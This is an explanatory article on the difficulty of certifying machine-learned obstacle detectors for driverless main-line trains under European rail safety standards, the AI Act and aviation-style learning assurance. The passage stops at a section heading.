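# Certifying machine-learned obstacle detection for driverless trains

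## Driverless trains and the task of detecting obstacles

A driverless train is controlled by a technical system, with no driver in the cab. Metros have carried passengers this way for more than forty years. On ordinary European main and regional lines, which have level crossings, open platforms and long unfenced stretches, driverless running is still at the trial stage. The main thing missing there is obstacle detection, an on-board function that finds people or objects on or near the train's own track and triggers a response. In practice, the core of that function is a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from example data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Rail approval was developed for hand-written software and has no settled way to establish that a trained network is safe enough.

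### Grades of automation

The rail industry describes automation on a scale from 0 to 4, called the Grade of Automation (GoA). *Railway applications* (2025), a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines the grades for urban passenger lines. It does not apply to lines under specific railway regulations unless the responsible authority decides otherwise. The EU Agency for Railways (ERA) has adopted the definition for main lines in its glossary entry *Grade of Automation*, without the reference to urban transport. In both versions, a grade records how staff and the system share the basic functions of running a train. The table follows the breakdown in *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* by Athar, Kamal and colleagues (2026).

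| Grade | Who drives | Who watches the track | Staff on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoA0 | Driver, on sight | Driver | Driver |
| GoA1 | Driver, with automatic protection against overspeed | Driver | Driver |
| GoA2 | System accelerates and brakes | Driver | Driver |
| GoA3 | System | System | Attendant |
| GoA4 | System | System | None |

The hard step is from GoA2 to GoA3. At GoA2 the system may do all the accelerating and braking, but a person still looks out of the front window. At GoA3 nobody has that job, and the attendant may be helping a passenger at the far end of the train.

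Metro operators made driverless trains possible by removing the need to look out for obstacles. *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (Bätz, Klasek and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with restricted access to the track and doors along the platform edge, trains can run on the assumption that the track is clear. Engineers call such a line a "horizontal lift". *OSDaR23* (Tagiew, Klasek and colleagues, 2023) gives the Nuremberg U-Bahn as an example. Honolulu, which has the most extensive automated transit line in the United States according to Fortune's *The transit world is where innovation goes to die* (2026), elevated its track. By the end of 2020, 48 cities had fully automated metro lines, totalling more than 1,350 km, according to *Automated metros* by the public transport association UITP.

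A national railway cannot copy this. In *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric*, Tagiew (2023) considers fencing main lines uneconomic. Regional lines are even more exposed. In *The Latest Advancements in Fully Automated Train Operation*, Gurnik, Matowicki and colleagues plan driverless trials on a Czech regional line that has several unprotected level crossings in about 20 km.

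### What the signalling does not cover

A railway needs a person watching from the cab because its safety equipment serves a different purpose, which is to keep trains apart and within their speed limits. The interlocking, the logic that sets routes, clears a route only if no other route conflicts with it. Train protection then holds each train to what the interlocking has granted. In the radio-based form of the European Train Control System (ETCS), a trackside computer sends the train a movement authority, meaning permission to run up to a certain point, and the on-board unit applies the brakes if the train is about to exceed it.

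Trackside equipment detects trains by their wheels, so it cannot detect a person or a fallen tree on the track, and the signalling will still allow a train to approach at full line speed. Gurnik and colleagues point out that ETCS was not originally designed to detect obstacles. Their trial train needs an extra software layer between ETCS and the automation so that it can react to obstacles without changes to ETCS itself.

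According to Eurostat figures quoted by Tagiew, 64.5% of the people who died in EU railway accidents in 2021 were killed by moving trains away from level crossings, and 34.3% died in level-crossing accidents. All other accidents, including collisions between trains, accounted for 1.2%. These figures exclude suicides, of which there are more than 2,000 a year. Signalling keeps trains apart very well, and nearly all the remaining deaths happen in accidents it is not designed to prevent.

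### Stopping distance and what it asks of a sensor

A train cannot swerve. It avoids a collision only if it detects the obstacle from further away than it needs to stop, a condition that *A Review of Vision-Based On-Board Obstacle Detection and Distance Estimation in Railways* puts at the centre of the problem. The stopping distance is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t the delay between detection and full braking, and a the deceleration. Take t = 2 s and a = 0.7 m/s² as illustrative values. At 40 km/h, or 11.1 m/s, the train covers 22 m before the brakes bite and 88 m while they work, 110 m in total. At 160 km/h the two parts are 89 m and 1,411 m, so the train needs about 1,500 m. The speed has gone up fourfold and the distance almost fourteenfold, because the braking part grows with the square of the speed.

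The braking distances of real trains vary widely around these values. The same review gives about 700 m for a freight train carrying 2,000 tonnes of cargo at 80 km/h, while the formula with the values above gives just under 400 m. Tagiew calculates 652 m for a train at 130 km/h with stronger brakes (1 m/s²) and no delay; the illustrative values give about 1,000 m. In *LiDAR-Guided Monocular 3D Object Detection for Long-Range Railway Monitoring*, Dominguez Sanchez, Diaz Ortiz and colleagues (2025) cite a typical braking distance of 70 m for cars. This difference is one reason why a detector developed for cars can't simply be used on trains.

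Distance also shrinks the target. Shoulder width is a little over 0.4 m in the average adult, according to Hajj Assaf, von Einem and colleagues (2022), in *High-Precision Low-Cost Gimballing Platform for Long-Range Railway Obstacle Detection*. At 1,500 m that is an angle of about 0.015 degrees. The sharpest cameras on the vehicle that recorded the OSDaR23 data set in Hamburg produce images 4,112 pixels wide. Suppose that such a camera covers a horizontal angle of 30 degrees and that the person is 1.7 m tall:

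| Speed | Stopping distance | Size of the person in the image (width × height) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 110 m | 28 × 119 pixels |
| 80 km/h | 400 m | 8 × 33 pixels |
| 130 km/h | 1,000 m | 3 × 13 pixels |
| 160 km/h | 1,500 m | 2 × 9 pixels |

A longer lens with a 10-degree view enlarges the person at 1,500 m to about 6 by 27 pixels, but it covers a width of only about 260 m at that distance, so the track leaves the image in a curve. Tagiew and colleagues therefore call for several cameras with narrow views, pointed at different angles.

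Human drivers do not detect obstacles at these distances either. In measurements that Tagiew collected, the median distance at which drivers detected a person on the track was 240 m by day and less than 60 m at night. With the brake values above, a train can stop within 240 m from about 60 km/h, and within 60 m from less than 30 km/h. On a fast line, the driver therefore usually cannot stop in time for a person, and Tagiew describes the task on railways as damage limitation more than prevention. Early braking can still give people time to escape. If the train in the 130 km/h example starts to brake and sounds its horn 350 m from a stranded car, the occupants have eleven seconds to get out before it hits the car at about 88 km/h, which would likely kill anyone still inside.

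By the same arithmetic, a train travelling at 160 km/h would still run people over if its automatic detector only equalled the driver. The German AutomatedTrain project kept its driverless runs to 40 km/h for this reason.

### From the sensor to the brake

The chain begins with the sensors, and each kind has a limitation. Cameras are cheap and give fine detail, but a single image contains no direct measurement of distance. A lidar times the reflections of laser pulses to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points, but its range is short for a railway. Hajj Assaf and colleagues put the range of dense lidars at under 300 m, Dominguez Sanchez and colleagues put it at 250 to 500 m, and *SynRailObs* (2025) mentions a lidar method that works up to 500 m. Even 500 m is only enough for a train to stop from about 90 km/h. Radar reaches beyond 1,000 m, but at that distance it detects large metal objects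 and not people. Thermal cameras show a warm body in the dark but miss a fallen tree that is the same temperature as its surroundings.

Test vehicles therefore carry many sensors. The OSDaR23 vehicle had six colour cameras, three infrared cameras, six lidars and a radar. Hajj Assaf and colleagues instead built a motorised mount that aims a single long-range laser beam at a suspicious spot, which another system must first find. The mount must point to within 0.0075 degrees to hit a person at 1,500 m, and it reached a precision of about 0.006 degrees in an indoor test.

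To find obstacles, the neural network takes in the brightness values of the pixels, passes them through many layers of weighted sums with a simple non-linear step in between, and outputs a list of boxes. Each box has a class, such as "person" or "road vehicle", and a confidence score. In a test in *Deep Learning-Driven Pose Extraction and Spatiotemporal Refinement for Human Detection*, a thermal-image detector located a person standing on the track 150 m away to within 4 m, with a confidence of about 80%. Estimating distance from a camera image gets much harder as objects get further away. In the camera-only system of Dominguez Sanchez and colleagues, the module that makes the first distance estimate was off by 10 m on average for objects within 50 m, and by 75 m for objects between 200 and 250 m away. When the researchers validated a later stage separately, it estimated the distance to people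 to within about a metre.

Some systems detect obstacles without a neural network. The driving software in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (2025) only checks whether any cluster of lidar points lies inside the clearance gauge, the envelope that must stay free for the train to pass. It does not distinguish a person from a branch. This check is much easier to reason about than a neural network, but it works only within the lidar's range, and its developers intended it for trains that drive on sight.

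A system that detects a person must also determine the train's path to establish whether that person is an obstacle. A worker beside the next track is not an obstacle, and neither is a train at the opposite platform. *Train Ego-Path Detection on Railway Tracks Using End-to-End Deep Learning* (Laurent, 2024) uses a second network solely to find the train's own track, including the branch the train will take at a switch. Laurent marked the correct rails in 7,917 images to train the network, ending the marking at the switch wherever the position of the blades was unclear. The network's output overlapped the correct track area by 97.5%. Earlier methods highlighted every track the train could reach. Laurent objects that one of those tracks may lead straight into a standing vehicle, which would set off a false alarm.

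Around the predicted path, the system then defines the tube of space that the train will sweep through, and it treats anything inside the tube as an obstacle. Tagiew warns that on a curve, a small error in the distance is enough to wrongly place an object inside or outside the tube.

In Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain*, the software compares detected objects with a digital map of the line, so that it does not mistake a signal post or other fixed installation for an intruder. This works only if the train's position is right. ETCS derives position mainly from wheel rotation and transponders in the track. That may not be good enough for driverless running, so Gurnik and colleagues add satellite positioning and inertial sensors.

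In the last step, a separate processing module on the AutomatedTrain vehicle chooses between sounding the horn, braking and informing the control centre, which are the only options a train has.

### How a detector learns, and how it goes wrong

Training needs labelled examples. *A Multi-Sensor Dataset for Monitoring the Operational Environment of Rail Vehicles* (Diotallevi, Gudiño and colleagues, 2026) describes how the German infrastructure company DB InfraGO and a contractor made a set of them. Annotators marked objects in the lidar point clouds, software projected the markings onto the camera and radar images, and the team checked and corrected the results. DB InfraGO reviewed about 5% of the data at the end. The set has just over 7 million labels, but they come from only 88 minutes of recordings, so the same person is labelled in many frames. About 1.45 million of the labels are for persons,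 but only some 11,400 are for animals and 225 for wheelchairs.

During training, a program compares the network's boxes with the labels and shifts each weight slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this many times over the whole set. No one enters a definition of a person. The weights settle at values that reproduce the labels, and the developers hope these values will also work on images outside the set.

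Developers test detectors on images they held back from training. Bätz and colleagues took two detectors already trained on everyday photographs, trained them further on 1,500 railway images and tested them on 500 images from different places. For persons, the better detector's score rose from 54.5 to 71.2 out of 100. This score, the average precision, combines how many people the detector finds with how many of its boxes are correct. A box is correct if it and the label share at least half of their combined area. The score also treats each image separately, whereas a train approaching a person collects many images of them. A score of 71 is therefore not an estimate of how often a train would miss someone, but it gives little reason to think the problem is solved.

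A detector can miss a real obstacle (a false negative) or report one that is not there (a false positive, or false alarm). Developers trade one error against the other when they set the confidence threshold, the score above which a box counts as a detection. With a lower threshold, the train stops for more people but also for more shadows and bushes.

Tagiew argues that false alarms must be much rarer than missed obstacles, because the track is clear almost all the time. As a rough calculation, a detector that processes ten images a second judges 36,000 images an hour. If it judged each image separately and raised a false alarm on one in a million, the train would make a needless emergency stop about every 28 hours of running. On many trains the emergency brake cannot be released until the train has stopped. Traffic backs up behind it, and the vehicle may be damaged. The system can reduce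 false alarms by waiting until several images in a row agree, but at 160 km/h the train travels 22 m during every half-second of waiting.

### Hazard, risk and safety integrity level

Safety engineers call a missed obstacle a hazard, meaning a state of the system that can lead to an accident. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, define the hazard for a driverless freight train as the detection module signalling "no obstacle" to the train's control unit when an obstacle is present. A false alarm is not a hazard under this definition, since it leaves the train standing. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, so the same hazard can carry a different risk on different trains. Gleirscher and colleagues accept a less strict target for freight partly because a collision endangers fewer people than on a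 passenger train.

The risk determines the safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4 for each safety function. The grade of automation does not determine the SIL; IEC leaves it to a risk analysis of each specific application. A SIL limits how often the function may fail dangerously. For SIL 3, the level that Gleirscher and colleagues use, the limit is one dangerous failure in ten million hours. The SIL also prescribes how rigorously developers must specify, build, review and test the function, because design mistakes, unlike worn-out parts, do not have a failure rate that anyone can look up. A reviewer can trace a requirement to the lines of hand-written code that fulfil it, but in a trained detector the requirement "detect a person" corresponds to millions of weights, none of which has a meaning that a reviewer could check.

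## Rail approval rules and why learned software does not fit them

No authority in Europe approves an obstacle detector by itself. *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*, by Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues, sets out the French national safety authority's position that an authorisation covers a whole vehicle or a whole fixed installation, never the learned part alone. The manufacturer of a driverless train must therefore show that the train is safe with the detector in it. The European standards for showing this assume that a developer can split each software requirement into smaller ones until every piece corresponds to some lines of code, which nobody can do for a trained network.

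### From hazard to authorisation

The legal basis for approving trains is Directive (EU) 2016/797, the interoperability directive, which sets essential requirements for every part of the railway. According to *State of the Art Risk Assessment and Certification for AI*, by Hussain, Caritey and Barbosa, an applicant must prove that a train meets these requirements and that its components work together safely before it may enter service. Where more specific rules do not settle a matter, the applicant must also prove that it followed the risk management process in Regulation (EU) 402/2013. The application goes to ERA, or to the national safety authority if the train will run in only one country and the applicant prefers that.

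Under Regulation 402/2013, the company proposing a change first judges whether it is significant for safety. The company considers how bad a failure could be, how new and complex the change is, whether it can be monitored in service or reversed, and which other recent changes it adds to. The regulation does not weight these criteria. It would be hard to call a neural network that watches for obstacles in place of a driver insignificant, since a failure could kill someone and the technology is new to main lines. For a significant change, the company must justify each risk by one of three accepted methods, and an independent assessment body checks the work.

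The detailed evidence follows standards from CENELEC, the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization. EN 50126 divides the life of a railway system into twelve phases, from concept to decommissioning. For the function "stop the train for a person on the track", engineers use the early phases to describe the train and the line, list hazards such as a missed person, and rate the risks. The analysis might give the function SIL 3, the level that Gleirscher and colleagues use for their freight train. The engineers then write requirements, for instance that the system must detect a standing adult at 400 m, and divide them among the cameras, the computer and the software. They build and assemble the parts, validate the complete system and submit it for acceptance. After that, the operator monitors it in service.

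CENELEC's *EN 50129* (2026) concentrates on the phases from system requirements to acceptance. It sets out the structure of the safety case, which CENELEC defines as a documented demonstration that a product meets its specified safety requirements. CENELEC approved the current edition on 20 April 2026 and published it in May. National standards bodies have until 31 May 2027 to adopt it and until 31 May 2029 to withdraw the previous edition. The main changes concern qualification tests, safety-related tools and cybersecurity, not machine learning. The standard is formally for signalling equipment, but Hussain and colleagues also count it among the standards behind the approval of on-board products.

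The software has its own standard, CENELEC's *EN 50716* (2023). It replaced EN 50128, for signalling software, and EN 50657, for software on rolling stock. National bodies had to withdraw both by 30 October 2026. EN 50716 has five levels of software integrity, which are Basic Integrity, the lowest, and SIL 1 to 4. Basic Integrity is for functions that may fail dangerously once in 100,000 hours or more often, and for functions unrelated to safety.

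CENELEC concedes that nobody knows how to prove that reasonably complex safety software contains no faults. EN 50716 therefore regulates how people develop software, with stricter demands at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). One person specifies the software requirements, a designer turns them into components, and an implementer writes the code. From SIL 1 upwards, somebody else must test each component. A verifier checks the output of every phase against the previous phase, and a validator decides whether the software is fit for release. At SIL 3 and 4, the validator must not report to the project manager.

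From SIL 1 upwards there is also an assessor, who judges whether the software is fit for its purpose. The assessor may work for the supplier but must be organisationally independent of everyone else on the project.

Britain authorises trains under its own law, through the Office of Rail and Road, but it uses the same technical standards. The United Kingdom is still a member of CENELEC, and the British Standards Institution has published the new EN 50129 as a British Standard and set the same withdrawal date for the old edition. A British developer of a learned detector would face the same difficulties with the standards as a German one.

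### Where a trained network breaks the chain

Boucault and colleagues observe that the safety demonstration for classic software consists of checking rules that people wrote. If the rules are complete, and the computer contains and executes them correctly, the software will produce the expected result. A developer can code the rules of a neural network just as perfectly and still get a detector that misses people, because its success depends on weights that no designer chose.

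Dmitriev and colleagues (2021) divided the resulting difficulties into traceability, coverage and verification. Thomas and Conrad (2025) work out what these difficulties mean for rail in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*.

Traceability means being able to follow each requirement to the design and code that fulfil it, and then to the tests that check it. EN 50716 makes it mandatory at SIL 3 and 4 and highly recommends it at SIL 1 and 2. An assessor can use it to check whether the code leaves out anything required and to find out why a given line of code is there. This still works for part of a learned detector, because requirements on the computer or on the time it may take to process an image can be traced to ordinary code. The requirement to detect a person can be traced to the training data, which Thomas and Conrad describe as an implicit record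 of the task, and from there to the weights, but no further.

The 225 wheelchair labels in the data set of Diotallevi and colleagues are an example of an implicit requirement. If a detector were trained on this set alone, those labels would be its entire specification for wheelchairs, and a reviewer could not tell from them whether a wheelchair lying on its side counts.

EN 50716 allows software to contain parts that the developer cannot trace adequately, provided the developer shows that these parts do not affect safety. A developer cannot show this for the weights of a learned detector, because they determine whether the train stops.

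Testers use coverage to judge whether the software has been tested enough. They first check that their tests exercise every requirement, which is difficult here for the reason just given. They also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests have run. If no test has run a piece of code, either the tests have a gap or the code does something nobody asked for. CENELEC highly recommends measuring structural coverage from SIL 1 upwards. At SIL 3 and 4, the measurement should normally include either branches (both outcomes of each decision) or every path through the program.

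A toy detector shows why this measurement is of little use for a network. The detector has a camera with four pixels, each dark (0) or bright (1), and it should report an obstacle whenever at least one pixel is bright. The program multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and subtracts 0.5. If the score is above zero, it reports an obstacle, and otherwise a clear track. Four weights of 1 would solve the task. Suppose, however, that the fourth pixel was dark in every training image. Training then never adjusts the fourth weight, which keeps the random value it started with, say −1. The score is

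x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₄ − 0.5

and the detector behaves as follows:

| Bright pixels | Score | Output | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.5 | Obstacle | Yes |
| None | −0.5 | Clear | Yes |
| Fourth only | −1.5 | Clear | No |
| First and fourth | −0.5 | Clear | No |

Testing the image in the top row runs every line of the program except the one that reports a clear track. Testing the image in the second row runs that line too, so the two tests together cover all statements, branches and paths. The detector gives the right answer for both images but misses 4 of the 15 possible obstacles.

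If a programmer had made the same mistake by writing a special rule for a bright fourth pixel, the rule would have had its own branch. Neither test image would have triggered that branch, and the coverage report would have shown the gap. In the network, the mistake is the number −1, which the program used in both tests, so the coverage report did not reveal it.

Thomas and Conrad point out that a single randomly chosen input can also run most of the code in a real detector, because each image normally passes through all the layers. The code it misses is mostly in the software around the network, such as the part that discards overlapping boxes. Running the code covers very little of the range of possible images. At 400 m a person may fill only 8 by 33 pixels, but with 256 shades of grey per pixel that patch can take about 10⁶³⁶ different forms. Thomas and Conrad know of no generally accepted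 way to measure the structural coverage of a learned component.

Verification, as Dmitriev and colleagues use the term, concerns human review. Under EN 50716, source code must be readable and understandable, and reviewers check whether it implements the design. From SIL 1 upwards, CENELEC also highly recommends static analysis, which examines code without running it. Neither review nor static analysis works on a network's weights. Thomas and Conrad consider the loss of review less complete than the loss of traceability, because tests on suitable data sets can support some of the objectives that reviews served.

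All this makes later changes expensive. Before changing approved software, a developer must determine which parts the change affects and what to retest. After correcting one hand-written component, the developer can often show that the others still work as before. But if the developer retrains a detector with 500 new images of wheelchairs, every weight may shift. Nobody can show by inspection that the detector still finds adults at night, so it is safest to assume that the whole test campaign must be repeated.

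Developers use neural networks to detect obstacles because nobody has managed to write down in full what a person looks like. CENELEC also sees the value of machine learning in tasks whose requirements are hard to specify completely. A hand-written detector could satisfy every clause on traceability, coverage and review and still be worse at finding people than a learned one, since these checks only compare the code with its requirements. This is a good argument against excluding learned software from trains, but other evidence would still be needed in place of the checks, and the standard does not specify any.

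### Machine learning in EN 50716

EN 50716 deals with machine learning in two places. One is Table A.3, a binding table in Annex A that ranks techniques for software architecture and includes "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" among its nineteen entries.

| Software integrity level | Ranking | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Basic Integrity | – | No recommendation for or against |
| SIL 1 and 2 | NR | Positively not recommended |
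| SIL 3 and 4 | NR | Positively not recommended |

A developer may still use a technique ranked "not recommended" but must record the reasons in the software quality assurance plan. Some techniques unrelated to AI have the same ranking, such as backward recovery, in which a program that detects a fault returns to an earlier saved state.

EN 50716 lists approved combinations of techniques, such as defensive programming together with error-detecting codes, fully defined interfaces and a structured design method. If a developer uses one of these combinations, the assessor must accept the choice and checks only that the developer has applied the techniques correctly. A developer who uses any other set has to justify it, and the assessor "may" find it acceptable. A developer who wants to use a trained network at SIL 3 therefore has to persuade the assessor, and the standard contains no criterion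 for judging the justification.

The ranking is the same from SIL 1 to SIL 4, and only Basic Integrity avoids it. This gives developers a reason to require little of the network and leave most of the safety burden to other components. Thomas and Conrad take a similar view. They expect a learned component, with careful work on data and testing, to reach something like Basic Integrity, or perhaps a first level of safety integrity, and they rely on the architecture of the whole system for the rest.

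The other place is Annex C, which is explanatory and not binding. There CENELEC separates the conventional parts of a learned system from the rest. The program that contains the network and the algorithm that trains it are ordinary software, and if the application needs a SIL, developers must write them according to the standard. The same methods suit the software of the computer on which the network runs. For the trained behaviour, CENELEC lists four challenges and is not confident that existing techniques, or those under development, can solve them:

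- The training data must contain enough cases to make it sufficiently unlikely that the train meets a situation missing from them.
- Nobody can analyse the structure of the trained software, so testers do not know what their tests cover and cannot fill the gap with static analysis.
- A network is useful because it generalises to cases that nobody specified. For those same cases, a validator has no specification against which to check that it has learned the right function.
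- Small changes to an image can completely change the network's answer, partly because the network has learned statistical correlations and no causal relations.

The annex contains no method for dealing with any of them. According to CENELEC, in 2023 there was a lot of research on verifying machine learning but no generally recognised good practice.

### The draft amendment of 2026

In April 2026 CENELEC sent its members a draft amendment, *EN 50716:2023/prA1* (2026). It changes the clauses on support tools and architecture, Annex A, and the text on machine learning in Annex C, where the changes are longest. It adds notes, clarifications and guidance, including some on generative AI, but no new technical requirements.

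EVS's *EN 50716:2023/prA1* (2026), a project description on the Estonian standards body's website, gives the reasons. The working group saw no basis for less restrictive provisions because standards for verifying and validating AI in safety-critical fields are still at an early stage. It also wanted to clear up misunderstandings about the table in Annex A, which covers the architecture of safety-related software. The table's "not recommended" does not strictly apply to the tools engineers use to write and test that software. The group also planned to give examples of uses for machine learning outside safety-critical functions.

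The amendment should give clearer guidance to engineers who want to draft test cases with a language model. It offers little help to those who want a network to decide whether a train brakes, because the recommendations in the table are unchanged.

The comment period ended on 26 June 2026. EVS lists the amendment as a draft, so it may still change and nobody may refer to it as a European Standard. The 2023 text applies unchanged unless CENELEC adopts the amendment. Under the proposed timetable, national bodies would have twelve months to adopt the amendment and three years to withdraw conflicting standards.

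### What the French authority would want to see

Boucault and colleagues ask what evidence would allow them to authorise the train. They consider a formal proof of a network's accuracy out of reach for now and assume that the safety demonstration will be partly statistical. An applicant would have to demonstrate a stated level of accuracy under stated conditions of use, which might include a maximum speed and a range of light and weather.

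Because they authorise the whole train, they consider only detector errors that change what the train does. In one of their examples, a detector sorts what lies ahead into six classes: no obstacle, human, animal, tree, rock and smoke. The train makes an emergency stop for a human, an animal, a tree or a rock, so confusing a tree with a rock does no harm. In smoke it should speed up to the permitted maximum, because of the risk of fire. The safety demonstration therefore needs two figures, one for how reliably the system detects that something is there and one for how reliably it recognises smoke. A single accuracy score averaged over all six classes would not give either figure.

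They trace the errors peculiar to machine learning to three sources. The type of network may be unable to represent the true boundary between, say, a signal that shows "proceed" and everything else. The training data may not represent every situation in the area of use. Training may settle on weights that are better than all similar ones, even though much better weights exist. Each source calls for different evidence, and a test score alone is not enough to determine which one caused a failure.

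A network can lose accuracy after approval without any change to its software, for instance when a sensor ages, when a new windscreen has a different tint or when the railway introduces a new design of signal housing. Boucault and colleagues therefore want a monitoring process. After an accident, investigators must also be able to reproduce what the network did, which requires the exact version that was running and a recording of its input. This is difficult if the network keeps learning in service, and Boucault and colleagues ask whether developers must freeze the weights before it enters service.

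The paper contains more than a dozen unanswered questions, including how to show that the training data represent the real line and how many tests are enough. So the authority can name the kinds of evidence it wants, but it has not yet decided how much of each is enough.

### How the AI Act reaches rail

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has not filled this gap. It imposes duties such as risk management, data governance and human oversight on providers of "high-risk" AI, which can include a safety component in a regulated product. Annex I divides the existing product laws into two sections, and the duties apply directly only to products under Section A, such as lifts. Section B contains most transport law, including the interoperability directive. Hussain and colleagues, who worked from a draft with different numbering, also noted that the directive was in this second group.

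Almost none of the Act applies directly to Section B products. Instead, Article 106 amends the interoperability directive to require the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it draws up rail specifications concerning AI safety components. Train manufacturers therefore face these requirements only through rail law, mainly the technical specifications for interoperability, which are the detailed EU rules for vehicles and signalling.

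Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the high-risk rules for stand-alone uses, such as those in recruitment, by 16 months to 2 December 2027, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. The rules for AI inside regulated products now apply from August 2028. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), an overview last updated in October 2026, the Act will take full effect in 2028. The maker of an obstacle detector will not come under a direct duty on either date. Even when the Commission revises the rail specifications, a general duty to use representative data would not settle what counts as representative for a given railway line.

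### Aviation's answer

Aviation has the same difficulties, since its software standard, DO-178C, also involves tracing requirements to code and measuring structural coverage. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further than the rail bodies in proposing an alternative. EASA's concept paper on machine learning introduces "learning assurance", which still requires applicants to follow and document a planned process but extends that process to the data and the training.

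EASA's proposed guidance roughly corresponds to these three problems. Applicants would show that their data sets are correct, complete and representative, to address the missing link between requirement and code. They would demonstrate that the network is robust and free of unintended behaviour instead of measuring structural coverage. Explanations of the network's outputs would give reviewers some of the information they can no longer get from reading the code. The number and strictness of the objectives depend on the risk. EASA has applied parts of the guidance to trial cases, including a camera-based landing aid from Daedalean and an automatic taxiing system with Boeing.

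A rail authority could borrow much of this, and Thomas and Conrad expect rail to adapt methods from aviation and from the car industry, which has its own document on AI safety, ISO/PAS 8800. However, the concept paper covers only AI that assists a person (Level 1) and AI that works in a team with one (Level 2). EASA left advanced automation (Level 3), the case that matters most for driverless trains, to a later document. The detector on a GoA4 train is closer to Level 3 because no person is also watching the track.

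EASA also describes the concept paper as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance. It was meant to prepare for formal rules and to help with individual approvals in the meantime. The European body EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE are jointly writing the matching industry standard, numbered ED-324 and ARP6983. They planned to publish it at the end of 2024, but it was still unreleased when Thomas and Conrad checked in January 2025.

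EASA reports that aviation's high safety standards are leading some applicants to return to knowledge-based AI, which works with explicit rules and facts. The rail equivalent is checking the clearance gauge with lidar, which needs no neural network.

Another proposal from aviation would replace the prescribed steps with an argument about the finished system. Under the "overarching properties" that Holloway set out in 2019, an applicant argues that the intended behaviour is right (intent), that the system delivers it (correctness) and that anything else in the system does no unacceptable harm (innocuity). An applicant with a trained detector would no longer have to trace weights to requirements. But innocuity would be hard to show, because the applicant would first have to find out what else the network has learned. In hand-written code, structural coverage helps to reveal such extra behaviour.

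## Setting the required detection reliability

The evidence for a detector can't be judged until someone decides how often it may miss an obstacle. European law does not set this limit. Regulation 402/2013 gives the company proposing a driverless train three ways to justify each risk, but all three are hard to apply to the risk of hitting a person on an open line. The targets researchers have proposed look far apart, partly because some are stated in failures per hour and others in failures per obstacle.

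### Three ways to accept a risk

The company can follow a code of practice, which ERA's glossary entry *Code of practice* defines as a written set of rules that can control one or more specific hazards when applied correctly. The code must be generally recognised in the rail sector, relevant to the hazard and available to the assessment body. If the company follows such a code, the risk counts as acceptable without further analysis.

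The company can also compare its train with a reference system, one that has already proved acceptably safe in use. Under the conditions quoted in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025), the reference system must still qualify for approval today, have functions and interfaces similar to the train's, and run under similar operational and environmental conditions.

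If neither a code nor a reference system covers the hazard, the company must make an explicit risk estimation, which means calculating the risk and showing that it is tolerable.

Europe's Rail's *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2025) applies all three. Engineers from Hitachi, the Swiss railway SBB and other companies analysed the software that drives a GoA3 or GoA4 train. They looked for codes and reference systems first. For each failure these didn't cover, they set a tolerable rate according to the severity of the accident it could cause, and relaxed the rate wherever independent equipment would catch the failure. Train protection catches speeding, for instance, but the signalling provides no backup if a person on the track goes undetected.

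The engineers left obstacle detection to a separate analysis, although they noted that detection and the train's reaction are hard to split from a safety point of view. They did not know whether anyone had planned to merge the two analyses.

### What existing codes cover

Braband, Kinas and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Analysis for Automatic Train Operation*, applied the regulation to driverless trains on German main lines. Their project, ATO-RISK, derived safety requirements for the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research. They found no code for detecting people on the open track but found codes for parts of the problem.

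One case concerns people who fall from a platform. The Nuremberg metro has run without drivers since 2008 under VDV 399, a specification from the German transport operators' association. Braband and colleagues apply it to main-line trains entering a station, because these are about as slow as metro trains and brake about as well. Its requirements correspond to SIL 1, or at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. The test object is a ball 30 cm across that weighs 10 kg, and the system need not detect anything smaller. Metro trains do not pass platforms at speed, so main-line trains that do need an explicit estimation.

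The other code is the law against trespassing. German railway regulations forbid unauthorised people to enter the tracks, and road traffic law gives trains priority at level crossings. Braband and colleagues accept these laws as a code of practice for trespassers and suicides. They still want the system to detect such people as well as it can, but set no target for doing so. Their explicit estimation covers children at play, people with impaired perception or mobility, people who have slipped down a bank, and track workers.

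This division follows the regulation, but a camera cannot make it, because at 400 m a trespasser looks the same as a confused person who has wandered onto the line. The law does not physically prevent either from being on the track. Other developers set a different boundary. Zeller's (2025) keynote *safe.trAIn*, on a German research project into safe AI for driverless regional trains, lists trespassers among the people the system must detect.

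### Metros, ore trains and drivers as reference systems

Existing driverless trains offer few targets to copy. Thomas and Conrad reject metros as a general reference because metros run in a protected environment, and only selected targets carry over. Rio Tinto's ore trains in Australia run at GoA4 on a long surface railway, but they are no help either because they cross desert and, according to Lahneche, Haag and colleagues (2024) in *Analysing Railway Accidents*, do not need obstacle detection.

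The remaining candidate is the human driver, who Tagiew and Balaji argue can legally serve as the reference system. The regulation requires only similar functions and interfaces, so a developer does not have to reproduce everything a driver does. The developer only has to list the driver's functions and compare the machine with the driver on each one it takes over. Tagiew and Balaji report a consensus that an ordinary colour camera is similar to the human eye, which would make the comparison fairly simple for a camera-based system.

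A lidar has no human counterpart, so a system that relies on it would have to reach at least the same level of safety in another way, such as by explicit estimation. Tagiew and Balaji point out that someone would still have to measure the driver's performance. Cogan and Bosch note that the whole approach assumes today's railway, with its drivers, is already safe enough.

### The targets from explicit estimation

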